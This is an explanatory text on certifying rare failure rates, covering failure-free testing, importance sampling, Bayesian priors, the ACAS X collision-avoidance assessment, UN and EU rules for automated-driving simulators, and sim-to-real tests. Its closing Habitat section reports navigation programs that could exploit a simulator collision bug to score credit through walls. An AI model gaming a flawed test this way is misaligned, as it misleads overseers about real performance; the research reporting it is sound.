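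Some changes go unnoticed, such as a gradual loss of grip or a supplier's new film. But every pick after delivery is a real trial, so the company can watch for these changes at little cost. It could check each successive group of 200 box picks and investigate when 17 or more fail. If the robot still succeeds in 95% of box picks, about one group in forty will trigger a false alarm. If its success rate has fallen to 90%, about four groups in five will trigger an investigation. A warehouse that handles several thousand boxes a day would probably learn of the problem within hours, if it reliably records dropped parcels.

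## Certifying that a failure is rare

Dropped boxes are common enough to count, but injuries should be far rarer. Suppose the buyer adds a second criterion, which requires 95% confidence that the robot makes fewer than one injurious contact (one that hurts a person) per million operations (complete picks). Nobody was hurt in the 200 paired picks, but that result is compatible with an injury rate of up to 1.5%, which is 15,000 times the limit.

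### The rule of three

If the robot hurts someone with probability p in each operation, and the operations are independent, the chance of n operations without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company wants n to be so large that a robot exactly at the limit would get through only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

This approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For a limit of one in a million, the company needs about 3 million real operations without an injury. If one injury occurs, it needs about 4.7 million in total.

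A robot that meets the criterion can easily fail this test. One twice as safe as required has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million operations without an injury, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

At 5,000 picks a day each, a hundred robots would need six days to finish the test, compared with 600 days for one robot. The greater problem is that people have to work beside the robots during the test. A robot ten times worse than the limit would hurt someone about once every 100,000 operations.

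Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did the same calculation for automated cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating a death rate that low to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. For injuries and crashes, which are much more common, a few million miles without one could be enough.

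### When no feasible test is long enough

Some industries require much lower failure rates. Civil aircraft makers often have to keep catastrophic failures of a system below one per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

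Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so engineers could expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000.

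Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a failure-free test implies about future failures. For an observer who starts with no other information, the chance that a system runs for a further time t after running without failure for t₀ is t₀/(t₀ + t). If the warehouse robot completes 3 million operations without an injury, this observer should give only even odds that it will complete another 3 million without one. The observer could be 95% confident only about the next 158,000.

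Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't close the gap, because testers tend to find the frequent faults first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less. In data on several large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Computers have since become fast enough for engineers to simulate far longer tests. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They accepted that longer tests help, but warned that confidence then depends on whether the test software and the program that judges the results are trustworthy. The limit on what a test can support depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget, and they rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that it is a fixed number.

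### Importance sampling

The company could simulate millions of operations without putting anyone at risk. But at one injury per million operations, 3 million runs would contain only about three injuries, too few for a precise estimate. The relative error, which is the standard error divided by the estimate, is roughly one over the square root of the number of injuries. To reduce it to 10%, the company needs about 100 injuries and therefore about 100 million runs. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) gives this inefficiency as the reason for using importance sampling, in which engineers simulate dangerous cases more often than they occur and then correct the estimate for the difference.

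Suppose the robot has a light curtain and a camera, and either can stop the arm when somebody reaches into the bin. An injury requires both sensors to drop out during the same operation. The programmers set each sensor to drop out once in 10,000 operations, independently of the other, and cautiously assume that a person is always within reach. The simulated injury rate should then be 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million.

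The engineers now make each sensor drop out in one run in ten. Both drop out in about 1,000 of 100,000 runs. Each of these injuries gets a weight equal to its probability under the original settings divided by its probability under the new ones:

weight = (0.0001 × 0.0001) / (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.000001

The estimate is 1,000 × 0.000001 / 100,000, which is again one in 100 million, with a relative error of about 3%. Without importance sampling, the company would need about 100 billion runs for the same precision. This example could be solved by multiplying two numbers, but a realistic simulator contains many such events that interact over time, and the same weighting works there.

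The method can miss dangers that the engineers didn't think to simulate more often. Suppose the simulator also contains a rare arm position that neither sensor can detect and that causes one injury per million operations. If the engineers oversample only the dropouts, there is a 90% chance that 100,000 runs will include no such injury. They would then report an injury rate of one in 100 million with a 3% error, although the rate in the simulator is a hundred times higher. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, acknowledge that choosing what to oversample is difficult, and describe a procedure that adapts the choice over several rounds.

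### A precise answer to the wrong model

If each sensor actually drops out 5 times in 10,000 operations, the true injury rate is 5 × 5 = 25 times the simulated rate, and running more simulations doesn't correct the error.

| Simulated runs | Estimated injuries per billion operations | Standard error | True rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.3 | 250 |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.03 | 250 |
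| 1 billion | 10 | 0.003 | 250 |

The true rate, one in 4 million, still meets the buyer's criterion, but it is a quarter of the maximum allowed rate instead of a hundredth. Driving simulations also depend on assumptions. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) estimates how often a car comes dangerously close to a collision, given an assumed probability distribution for traffic conditions and the behaviour of other vehicles. If the assumed traffic contains too few drivers who brake suddenly, the estimate will probably be too low.

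The company can easily correct this kind of error, because a single dropout hurts nobody and dropouts are common enough to count. In 100,000 logged operations, each sensor would drop out about 10 times at the simulator's rate and about 50 times at the true rate. The engineers can then recalculate the weights without repeating the simulation. Until they have the logs, they could treat the dropout rate as a range, as with a probability box.

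Independence is much harder to check. If both sensors share a power supply that fails briefly once in 100,000 operations, the injury rate is ten per million, ten times the buyer's limit and 1,000 times the simulated estimate. Butler and Finelli give a similar example in which several programs do the same job in case one fails. Each program fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for a hundred years and probably never see it.

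Programs written by different people do fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program, written by different programmers, on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

By the rule of three, the company needs about 3 million logged operations to show that the two sensors fail together less than once per million operations. It could at least collect them with nobody near the robot, provided the sensors work the same way when people are present.

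### Searching for failures

Engineers often want to find out how a system fails before they estimate how often it fails. Adaptive stress testing looks for failures using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get a high score. The program controls the chance events in a simulation and searches for the most probable way to make the system fail.

For aircraft, the failure is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes how a program searches for one. The simulator's sensors, aircraft and pilots are too complicated to control one by one, so the program chooses the seeds for the random number generators. Each step's score is the logarithm of its probability, and these scores add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability.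 A collision caused by several ordinary mishaps therefore scores higher than one that needs an extraordinary coincidence.

Searching for failures doesn't measure how often they occur. If the most probable failure sequence has a one-in-a-billion chance and 5,000 others are equally probable, the total failure rate is about five in a million. Finding many failures doesn't establish a high rate either, because the program was searching for them.

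| Method | What the company can claim | What it can't claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search | The system can fail in this way in the simulator | A failure rate, or that the system is safe because the search found nothing |
| Estimation | How often failures occur in the simulator, with a sampling error | The real failure rate, unless someone has validated the model and its probabilities |
| Mathematical proof | A stated property always holds under the listed assumptions | Anything about events that break those assumptions |

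A company can use the first two methods together. For example, a search may show that most simulated injuries begin with a parcel slipping towards the worker, so the engineers know to oversample slips when they estimate the rate.

### How engineers assessed ACAS X

Large passenger aircraft carry a system that warns pilots of nearby traffic and, if a collision seems likely, tells them to climb or descend. The older system, TCAS, follows rules written by experts. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table of penalties calculated in advance and recommends the manoeuvre with the lowest expected penalty. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that the US standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018 as the next standard.

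Near-collisions are too rare and dangerous to produce on purpose, so engineers simulated encounters between aircraft. Katz and colleagues explain that analysts built the encounter models from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They extracted the times when two aircraft came close and fitted two probability models to them. One generates the starting positions and speeds, and the other generates each second's movement from the last. The models preserve relationships between the variables, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. For aircraft under air traffic control, the analysts modelled both paths together, because a controller's instructions often affect both pilots.

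The engineers then ran encounters with and without the system and calculated the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near-collision with the system / probability without it

Earlier simulations suggested that TCAS cuts the risk about 8-fold if one aircraft has it (a risk ratio of 0.125) and about 62-fold if both have it and both pilots respond (0.016). The second figure depends as much on the pilots as on the software. In the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with the advice from TCAS.

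A risk ratio is less sensitive to some modelling errors than an absolute rate. If the encounter model doubles the number of near-collisions both with and without the system, the ratio stays the same. But the ratio changes if the model gets the mix of encounters wrong. Suppose a system prevents 99% of near-collisions when the other aircraft flies steadily and 50% when it turns late. The risk ratio is about 0.02 if late turns make up 2% of the near-collisions that would occur without the system, and about 0.06 if they make up 10%.

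Developers also flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests. Even if every encounter had ended safely, the rule of three would only have shown that the system fails in fewer than about 1.1% of such encounters. Katz and colleagues state that such tests are not meant to demonstrate the required safety. The tests have to keep the aircraft safely apart, so they leave out the most dangerous situations. The developers used the data to update and validate their simulation tools, and found several performance problems to correct.

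In a later nine-month evaluation, ACAS X flew in ordinary traffic across the United States. These flights showed that the traffic alerts and the software that tracks other aircraft needed changes. The scripted flights had tested whether the simulator responded correctly to a given encounter, while these showed whether the alerts were acceptable in normal use. Neither set of flights could measure how often the rarest encounters occur, so for those the assessment relied on the radar data and the analysts' choice of probability model.

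The developers also spent 15 months alternately testing the system in simulation and changing it. As with the robot's side grips, this can favour software that exploits errors in the simulator. Independent groups often evaluate such systems too, which gives some protection if they use different models.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The rule of three does not use anything the company knew before the test. A Bayesian analysis can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution for the injury rate, and nobody can justify its exact shape. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less. The company might state only that, before the test, it is 90% confident that the rate is at most one in 10 million. Of all the distributions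 that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

When the test produces no failures, the least favourable distribution has only two possible failure rates. It puts 90% of the probability at exactly one in 10 million, the worst rate that the statement allows. It puts the other 10% just above the buyer's limit of one in a million, because that is the unacceptable rate at which the robot is most likely to complete the test without a failure.

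After 830,000 operations without an injury, the calculation goes as follows. The better robot would get this far with a probability of 92%, and the worse one with a probability of 44%. The probability that the company has the better robot is therefore

0.90 × 0.92 / (0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.44) ≈ 95%

This 95% is the probability that the robot meets the limit, given the company's prior belief, and the number of operations needed depends heavily on that belief. Under the rule of three, 95% confidence means instead that a robot at the limit would pass the test only 5% of the time.

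| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10 million | Injury-free operations needed |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 95% | None |

In the last row, the company meets the criterion without testing the robot, so the buyer has to ask where the prior confidence came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on checks of the safety subsystems, the record of similar systems and failure-free simulated operation. But the simulator in the sensor example gave a failure rate of one in 100 million when the true rate was one in 4 million. A company that took the simulated rate as proof that the robot's failure rate was below one in 10 million would have been wrong.

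A record of past successes is also hard to build. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if someone starts with no opinion about a development method and then sees it succeed n times out of n, the probability they should give to the next success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, the company would need eight earlier robots that all met the target of one injury in 10 million operations. By the rule of three, showing this would take 30 million injury-free operations for each robot, or 240 million in total.

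A single injury during the test can eliminate the benefit of the prior. Suppose the company is again 90% confident at the start and assumes that no robot could have an injury rate below one in 100 million. After one injury, the least favourable distribution puts the 90% at that lowest rate, where an injury would be least likely. The company would then need about 5.4 million operations, more than the 4.7 million it would need without a prior.

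The basic method assumes that every operation has the same chance of failure and that the outcomes are independent. A software update or a busier warehouse can change the chance of failure, and a sensor that stays faulty for an hour can make the outcomes dependent. Zhao and colleagues extend the method to some changes in the system or its surroundings, but the company then has to justify what it believes about the failure rates before and after the change.

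The records also have to distinguish harmless failures from dangerous ones. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines software that decides whether to interrupt an automated vehicle's planned manoeuvre. This software can intervene unnecessarily or fail to intervene when it should. The paper shows that when the data record only the number of errors, even an analyst who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The warehouse company should therefore record whether its safety system stopped the arm without reason or missed a person's hand.

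If the company can't collect enough evidence before delivery, it could start with a few robots and add more as they operate without injuring anyone. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work that uses conservative Bayesian inference to plan such a staged release for automated vehicles. The first workers beside the robots would still face a risk that nobody has shown to be below the limit. Littlewood and Strigini regard accepting a weaker requirement at the start of a system's life as a social and political decision about risk that engineers' evidence can inform but not settle.

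## Automated driving under type-approval rules

In the European Union (EU), Japan and South Korea, manufacturers need type approval, which means an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can buy it. In the United States and Canada, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Under either system, it would take too long to drive the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Manufacturers of automated cars therefore rely heavily on simulators, and regulators have had to decide when to trust the results.

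On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, voted for the first global rules on automated driving systems. These systems do all the driving within stated limits, such as motorways in dry weather. The forum passed the same requirements in two legal forms: UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) for countries that use type approval, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) for a second group that includes the United States, Canada and China.

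### What the UN rules require

*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) summarises the requirements. The system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer has to support this claim with a safety case, a document that sets out safety claims and the arguments and evidence for them. The evidence has to combine simulation, track tests and drives on real roads. The manufacturer also has to run a safety management system, a set of procedures that covers the vehicle from development to daily use. Under the draft of GTR 26, independent auditors from inside and outside the company would periodically check the safety management system, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

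An authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that regulators audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. This coverage matters because a simulator can be accurate in every scenario it runs and still give a misleading success rate if the scenarios leave out a foreseeable event, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van.

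UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. Two weeks before the vote, experts proposed adding a paragraph to GTR 26 on simulation toolchains, the linked programs that simulate traffic, sensors and the car's motion. According to *ADS* (2026), a page on the vehicle-rule tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal would require manufacturers to document each toolchain's scope and identify its limitations.

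The rules set few fixed criteria that a simulator must meet. In March, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the drafts relied more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A separate guidance document will explain the requirements with examples, and its draft covers simulation credibility frameworks. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as its earliest adoption date.

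The framework also assumes that the driving software doesn't keep learning on the road. If it did, within days the system carrying passengers could differ from the one the manufacturer tested. The manufacturer can still update the software, which raises the problem described earlier, that the discrepancy changes with the system under test.

### When the rules take effect

News reports differ on when the rules would enter into force. UN News expected this in "roughly one month". The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) quotes the secretary of the responsible UN working party, who expected it in January 2027.

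R185 should take effect on 30 January 2027. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the countries in the agreement on 30 July 2026, and the regulation takes effect six months later unless more than one-fifth of them object. The agreement had 62 parties in June, so it would take 13 objections to stop the regulation. The June vote was unanimous among the parties that took part. For an earlier regulation on automated lane keeping, the United Nations (2020) sent out the notice on 22 July 2020, and the rules entered into force six months later, on 22 January 2021.

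The shorter period fits GTR 26. Sandhu and colleagues explain that a global technical regulation usually takes effect about a month after formal notification. The date matters little in practice, because the regulation doesn't bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law.

| | R185 | GTR 26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who uses it | The EU, Japan, South Korea and other type-approval countries | The United States, Canada, China and others |
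| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it; they recognise each other's approvals | None until a country adopts its own rules |
| Date | 30 January 2027, unless at least 13 countries object | About a month after notification, then whenever national rules take effect |

China has told the UN working party that its national regulation will build on the GTR draft with additional and more detailed provisions. The United States is less committed, and its road-safety agency, NHTSA, asked for public comments in January. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that decides it can't incorporate the text only has to notify the forum and explain why.

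R185 will therefore apply for at least a month before the forum can adopt the guidance on interpreting it. The first authorities to approve a vehicle will have to judge simulators using the regulation itself, drafts of the guidance and any experience they have with older rules.

### What the EU asks of a driving simulator

The most detailed of those older rules come from the European Union. Its Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, and Part 4 of its third annex explains how to assess a simulator. In the original text of 2022, the manufacturer has to work through these steps:

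| Step | What the manufacturer has to do |
| --- | --- |
| Versions | Store every version of the simulator that produced data for certification, and trace each result to its version |
| People | Show that both the team that validates the simulator and the team that uses it have suitable training |
| Data | Document the validation data and the calibration, and show that the data cover the functions the simulator stands in for |
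| Scope | List the assumptions, limitations and validation scenarios, and justify the tolerated gap between simulated and real results |
| Criticality | Grade each model and tool by the harm an error could do and by its influence on the driving system |
| Verification | Check the code, estimate the numerical error and find the settings that affect the result most |
| Validation | Compare the simulator with real measurements and show that it meets the thresholds set under "Scope" |
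| Uncertainty | Carry the uncertainty in inputs, settings and model structure through to the result, and add a safety margin |

The manufacturer collects all this in a "simulation handbook" and keeps it up to date for as long as it uses the simulator. The authority reviews the handbook and may run physical tests of its own. The assessment ends with an envelope, the range of uses for which the simulator may support an approval. This envelope is close to the validation domain described earlier, except that an authority has examined its limits.

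The envelope covers only the supporting evidence. The same annex also sets tests of the car's driving. At a toll station with some gates open and others closed, for instance, the car has to choose a proper gate and adapt its speed. The approval certificate lists the technical service that ran the tests, the driving software, and the conditions in which the car may drive. It has no separate entry for the simulator, so readers have to find the simulator's version in the handbook.

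The grading in the fifth row works much like V&V 40's model risk. Some tools get a full assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides about the rest. The verification row matches the checks described earlier. Simulators that use random numbers must also be able to replay any run exactly. CARLA would have failed this requirement after collisions in Chance and colleagues' tests.

For validation, the regulation suggests comparing how often the sensors detect an object, how positions and speeds change over time, or when the car starts to brake. It gives no number for how closely these must match. The manufacturer proposes the tolerance and has to justify it for the purpose of the test.

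The regulation calls the required agreement a "correlation threshold", which leaves room for a bad choice of measure. Simulated results can correlate perfectly with real ones and still all be too optimistic, as with the three grippers. An authority should therefore also ask by how many metres the simulated braking distances differ from the real ones.

Other provisions are weaker than their counterparts in defence and aviation:

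- The manufacturer may validate the complete simulator, but it may also choose to validate only parts of it, such as the camera model or the brakes. EASA's rules for flight simulators require tests of the whole device for good reason. A slightly late detection and a slightly long braking distance can each be within tolerance and together cause a collision.
- Part 4 has no rule like DoD's against validating a simulator with the data used to calibrate it. The manufacturer has to document both, so an attentive reviewer could notice the overlap.
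- The validation scenarios must be sufficient for the simulator to perform "in the same manner" in scenarios outside them. No set of tests can guarantee that. Rylko and colleagues' approach to helicopters, which allows extrapolation only with a physical model and a larger margin, is more realistic.
- One sentence on the team's expertise has two opposite readings. The authority "may not substitute its judgment" on the subject "with that of the manufacturer". Read literally, this forbids the authority to adopt the manufacturer's opinion. But the sentence before it makes the manufacturer's own demonstration the basis for the decision, which suggests that the drafters meant to stop the authority from overruling it.

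The uncertainty row is the most demanding if an authority takes it seriously. The regulation suggests estimating the uncertainty in the model's structure by comparing different modelling approaches. The spread between simulators gives only a minimum for that uncertainty, because the simulators may share an error. The manufacturer then has to introduce "proper safety margins", but the regulation doesn't explain how to calculate them.

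### A qualification scheme for simulators

In November 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gave authorities some help by publishing ISO/PAS 34506. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes it as the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) faster than a full standard.

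The scheme assesses a simulator's performance, the process of developing it and the way people use it. Each of these can go wrong while the others are sound. The simulated car may brake too well on wet roads, which is a fault in performance. A programmer may replace the tyre model without repeating the comparison with real tyres, which is a fault in the process. A test engineer may load summer tyres for a winter scenario, a fault in use that makes even an excellent simulator give a wrong answer. The technical specification thus includes Parker's point that a model has to suit its user as well as its target.

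Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada led the work, and Transport Canada funded the research behind it. A manufacturer can use the scheme to support its evidence for R185 but must still meet the regulation's own requirements. The scheme is too new for anyone to have published a study of whether simulators that pass it predict real driving better than those that don't. Wayve, a developer of driving software that contributed to the scheme, praised it but hoped it would be extended to the latest simulation methods.

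### How well driving simulators predict the road

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* suggests why regulators have been reluctant to specify tolerances. The survey covers 235 studies, selected from 4,195 publications, that measure or reduce the difference between simulated and real driving. Far more of them try to reduce the difference than to measure it, and the 76% that address reduction mainly do so by making traffic scenes and sensor data more realistic.

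Although 94% of the studies report some kind of measurement or validation, only 61 of them, about a quarter, report results from more than one of four families of metrics: the sensor data and what the software perceives in them, the driving system's behaviour, the vehicle's motion, and safety outcomes such as collisions. A team that measures only the first family can show that its simulated street looks more like a photograph, but it can't tell an authority whether the simulated car now brakes at the same moment as a real one. Even studies that cover several families don't necessarily show that an error in the images caused a difference in the braking.

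These percentages are not error rates for driving simulators, but the survey cites experiments in which different simulators gave results for the same driver-assistance system that differed from each other and from reality. In other experiments, only some of the failures found in simulation recurred on a physical vehicle. Some physical platforms are model cars such as the DonkeyCar, which have real cameras and motors and are cheap and safe to crash. However, a failure that recurs on a model car may not occur on a full-sized one with better brakes and several kinds of sensor.

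The same driving software can produce different results in open-loop and closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, the software receives a recording, and its decisions do not affect what comes next. In a closed-loop test, the software controls a simulated car, and the next image depends on where the car has gone. Suppose the software steers one degree too far to the left at 20 metres per second. In the closed loop, the car drifts about a metre in three seconds and may leave its lane. In the open loop, the recorded car stays in the middle of the road, so the error looks trivial in every frame. The survey cites studies in which the two kinds of test identified different inputs as causes of failure. A company that reports accuracy on recordings is therefore reporting the result of a proxy test for driving, even if every recording is real.

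Mixed tests are harder to interpret, because part of the equipment is real and part is not.

| Set-up | What is real | What is simulated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software in the loop | The driving software | Everything else |
| Hardware in the loop | The software and some of the car's final electronics | The rest of the car and its surroundings |
| Vehicle in the loop | The software and a whole car, on a track or test bed | Some or all of the road and traffic |
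| Track test | The car and the road | Nothing, though dummies stand in for people |

If a manufacturer's simulator closely matches a vehicle-in-the-loop test in which the real car received computer-generated images, the match supports the simulator's model of the brakes and steering but not its camera model. The survey therefore uses separate columns to record which parts of each approach were real and which parts of the reference it was compared with were real. A manufacturer could add the same two columns to its simulation handbook with almost no extra work.

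Simulations can closely match real drives on some quantities. Luo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.995 for the distance to the nearest vehicle, in simulations that started with recordings of the same drives. An authority could accept such a simulator for questions about that distance in similar traffic. It would need separate evidence for a scenario with a pedestrian at night, where the result depends on whether the camera detects the person in time.

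### Testing the predictions after approval

Once the cars are on the road, their safety record can be compared with what the simulator predicted. On paper, the EU regulation requires this. The manufacturer must submit a yearly report showing that safety performance is consistent with what was assessed before launch, with relevant events given per hour or per kilometre. It must also notify the authorities without delay of any critical occurrence, including any collision while the system is driving that injures someone badly enough to need medical help. The UN rules set similar deadlines, with follow-up reports due within 30 days where required and safety data due every year.

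A yearly report can reveal an inconsistency only if the cars have driven far enough. Suppose a manufacturer's simulator predicted two critical collisions per million kilometres, and the true rate is twice as high. The authority rejects the prediction if the chance of seeing at least as many collisions as were reported would be 5% or less were the prediction correct.

| Distance driven | Predicted collisions | Collisions needed to reject the prediction | Chance of noticing the doubled rate |
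| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million km | 2 | 6 | 21% |
| 5 million km | 10 | 16 | 84% |
| 10 million km | 20 | 29 | 97% |

A hundred robotaxis that each drive 50,000 km a year would cover the distance in the middle row. A small trial fleet would probably report no inconsistency in its first year even if the simulator were wrong by a factor of two. As with the significance tests described earlier, an authority shouldn't treat the lack of a reported inconsistency as confirmation that the simulator is accurate. It could ask the manufacturer to state in advance how large an error the first report could reveal.

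Errors can also offset each other in the total, as they did for bags and boxes in the warehouse. The manufacturer should therefore compare the rates separately for each type of road and collision, although each group will contain fewer events.

Reconstructing individual events gives more information per kilometre. Engineers rebuild a recorded event in the simulator, run the same software and check whether the simulated car does what the real one did. Some of the recordings needed should be available because the rules require automated vehicles to store safety-relevant data. The June amendments to GTR 26 proposed requiring images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it.

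Reconstructing only collisions biases the validation. Engineers can then measure what share of real failures the simulator passes (50% for the warehouse robot), but not how often it reports a failure where the real car drives safely, or how well it predicts the overall failure rate. To measure those, they also have to reconstruct a random sample of uneventful drives.

A developer can also simulate a real crash between two human drivers, replacing one of them with its own software. Such a study can suggest how many crashes the software might prevent. It doesn't validate the simulator, because no automated car was in the real crash and so there is no real response to compare with the simulated one. If the developer runs the study itself, as would be usual, outside readers also have to trust its choice of crashes and its assumptions about how the other driver would have reacted.

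The manufacturer also writes the yearly report. Under the EU regulation, the authorities can request the supporting data, and the manufacturer should tell the approval authority about any processing of the data beforehand. The first item on the EU's list covers safety-critical occurrences "known to the manufacturer", so a collision that the car failed to register might never appear in the report. Police and insurance records would be a useful check for such omissions.

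### Process or fixed thresholds

The UN and EU rules mostly regulate how a manufacturer establishes credibility, and leave the required accuracy open. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, objected to this in its comments on the draft GTR. It argued that a comparison with a hypothetical competent driver is insufficient without "objective evaluation criteria". It also wanted each safety case to be assessed independently, since otherwise the case could become a documentation exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its cars are safe enough. It asked for the distance driven along with the crash counts. The comments proposed no numerical threshold for the cars or their simulators.

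The objection is strongest where manufacturers certify themselves. In Germany or Japan, an authority that finds a tolerance too generous can refuse the approval. In the United States, the same safety case might go unread outside the company until something went wrong. If a country adopted GTR 26 without adding independent review, the required documentation would have little value.

The case for regulating the process is that vehicles and simulators vary. An error of 20 cm matters when a car passes close to a cyclist, but hardly matters when it follows a lorry at 50 metres. The EU regulation gives this variety as its reason for a general framework based on risk. A fixed list of tests would also encourage manufacturers to tune their simulators to the list. But an open framework makes the authority's job harder. Its engineers have to argue with a manufacturer that knows far more about the simulator,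 and two authorities may settle on different tolerances for the same product. Under R185, other countries would then have to recognise the more lenient approval.

The research doesn't yet support a universal tolerance for how realistic a simulated camera image must be, because few studies connect errors in the image to errors in the driving. A limit on how often the simulator wrongly passes the car is easier to defend. An authority could pick 60 scenarios at random from those that the car passed in simulation and repeat them on a track. If the real car passes all 60, the authority can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the simulated passes in that set are false. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 scenarios, all passed. Neither result would prove that the car is safe, and the most dangerous scenarios couldn't be repeated on a track. But the test works for any simulator, and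 the manufacturer can't prepare for the chosen scenarios in advance.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, checks manufacturers' simulations of driver-assistance functions against physical tests. Under its *Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* procedure, the manufacturer simulates a grid of test conditions and predicts a result for each cell. Euro NCAP picks cells at random, tests them physically and compares the measurements with the simulated data, using a standard score and defined performance indicators. If the simulator is wrong in one cell out of ten, ten random checks would miss every faulty cell about 35% of the time, and thirty checks about 4%. A manufacturer whose data fail the comparison may be able to simulate again. The tester should then draw new cells, because the first ones have become calibration data.

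Regulators are also considering simulation as an alternative to physical tests in other vehicle rules, where the missing numbers have become an open dispute. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) summarises France's report on a workshop held on 7 May with up to 55 participants. Most wanted to base the new provisions on the text for automated driving, but they still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels and the skills that auditors need. A later workshop compared a proposal from the UK and the European Commission with one from the car manufacturers' association. Afterwards, GlobalAutoRegs still listed credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins as unresolved. Participants suggested meeting again in January, when R185 should take effect.

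## Robots and learned world models

A robot that bumps into a cardboard box does much less harm than a car that hits a pedestrian, so roboticists can more easily repeat simulated tests in reality. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, did this for Habitat, an indoor simulator previously used for a contest in which programs steered a robot to given coordinates. The team built three obstacle layouts in a real room, scanned them into Habitat, and tested nine programs, for a total of 405 runs in the room and 405 in the simulated copy.

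With settings close to the contest's, nearly all the programs almost always reached the goal in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The team calculated the correlation between the nine simulated success rates and the nine real ones, and called it the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC). It was 0.18, so success in simulation poorly predicted success in the real room.

### A shortcut through the wall

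Much of the fault lay in how Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along the wall instead of stopping. The contest also scored programs on the length of their route, and Habitat measured each step as a straight line from start to finish. A robot that slid around a corner therefore got credit for a path that cut through the wall. Three of the nine programs had trained with sliding switched on, so they could learn to exploit it. Sliding still raised the simulated route-length scores of five of the six that had trained without it. A real robot can't slide this way because its bump sensors stop it on contact.

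Kadian and colleagues then tried Habitat with sliding on and off, each with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best match came with sliding off and no movement error.

| Measure | Contest settings | After retuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SRCC for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| SRCC for success weighted by route length | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of programs in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

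Retuning also brought the simulated scores closer to the real ones. On the route-length score, which runs from 0 to 1, the average gap fell from 0.14 to 0.05.

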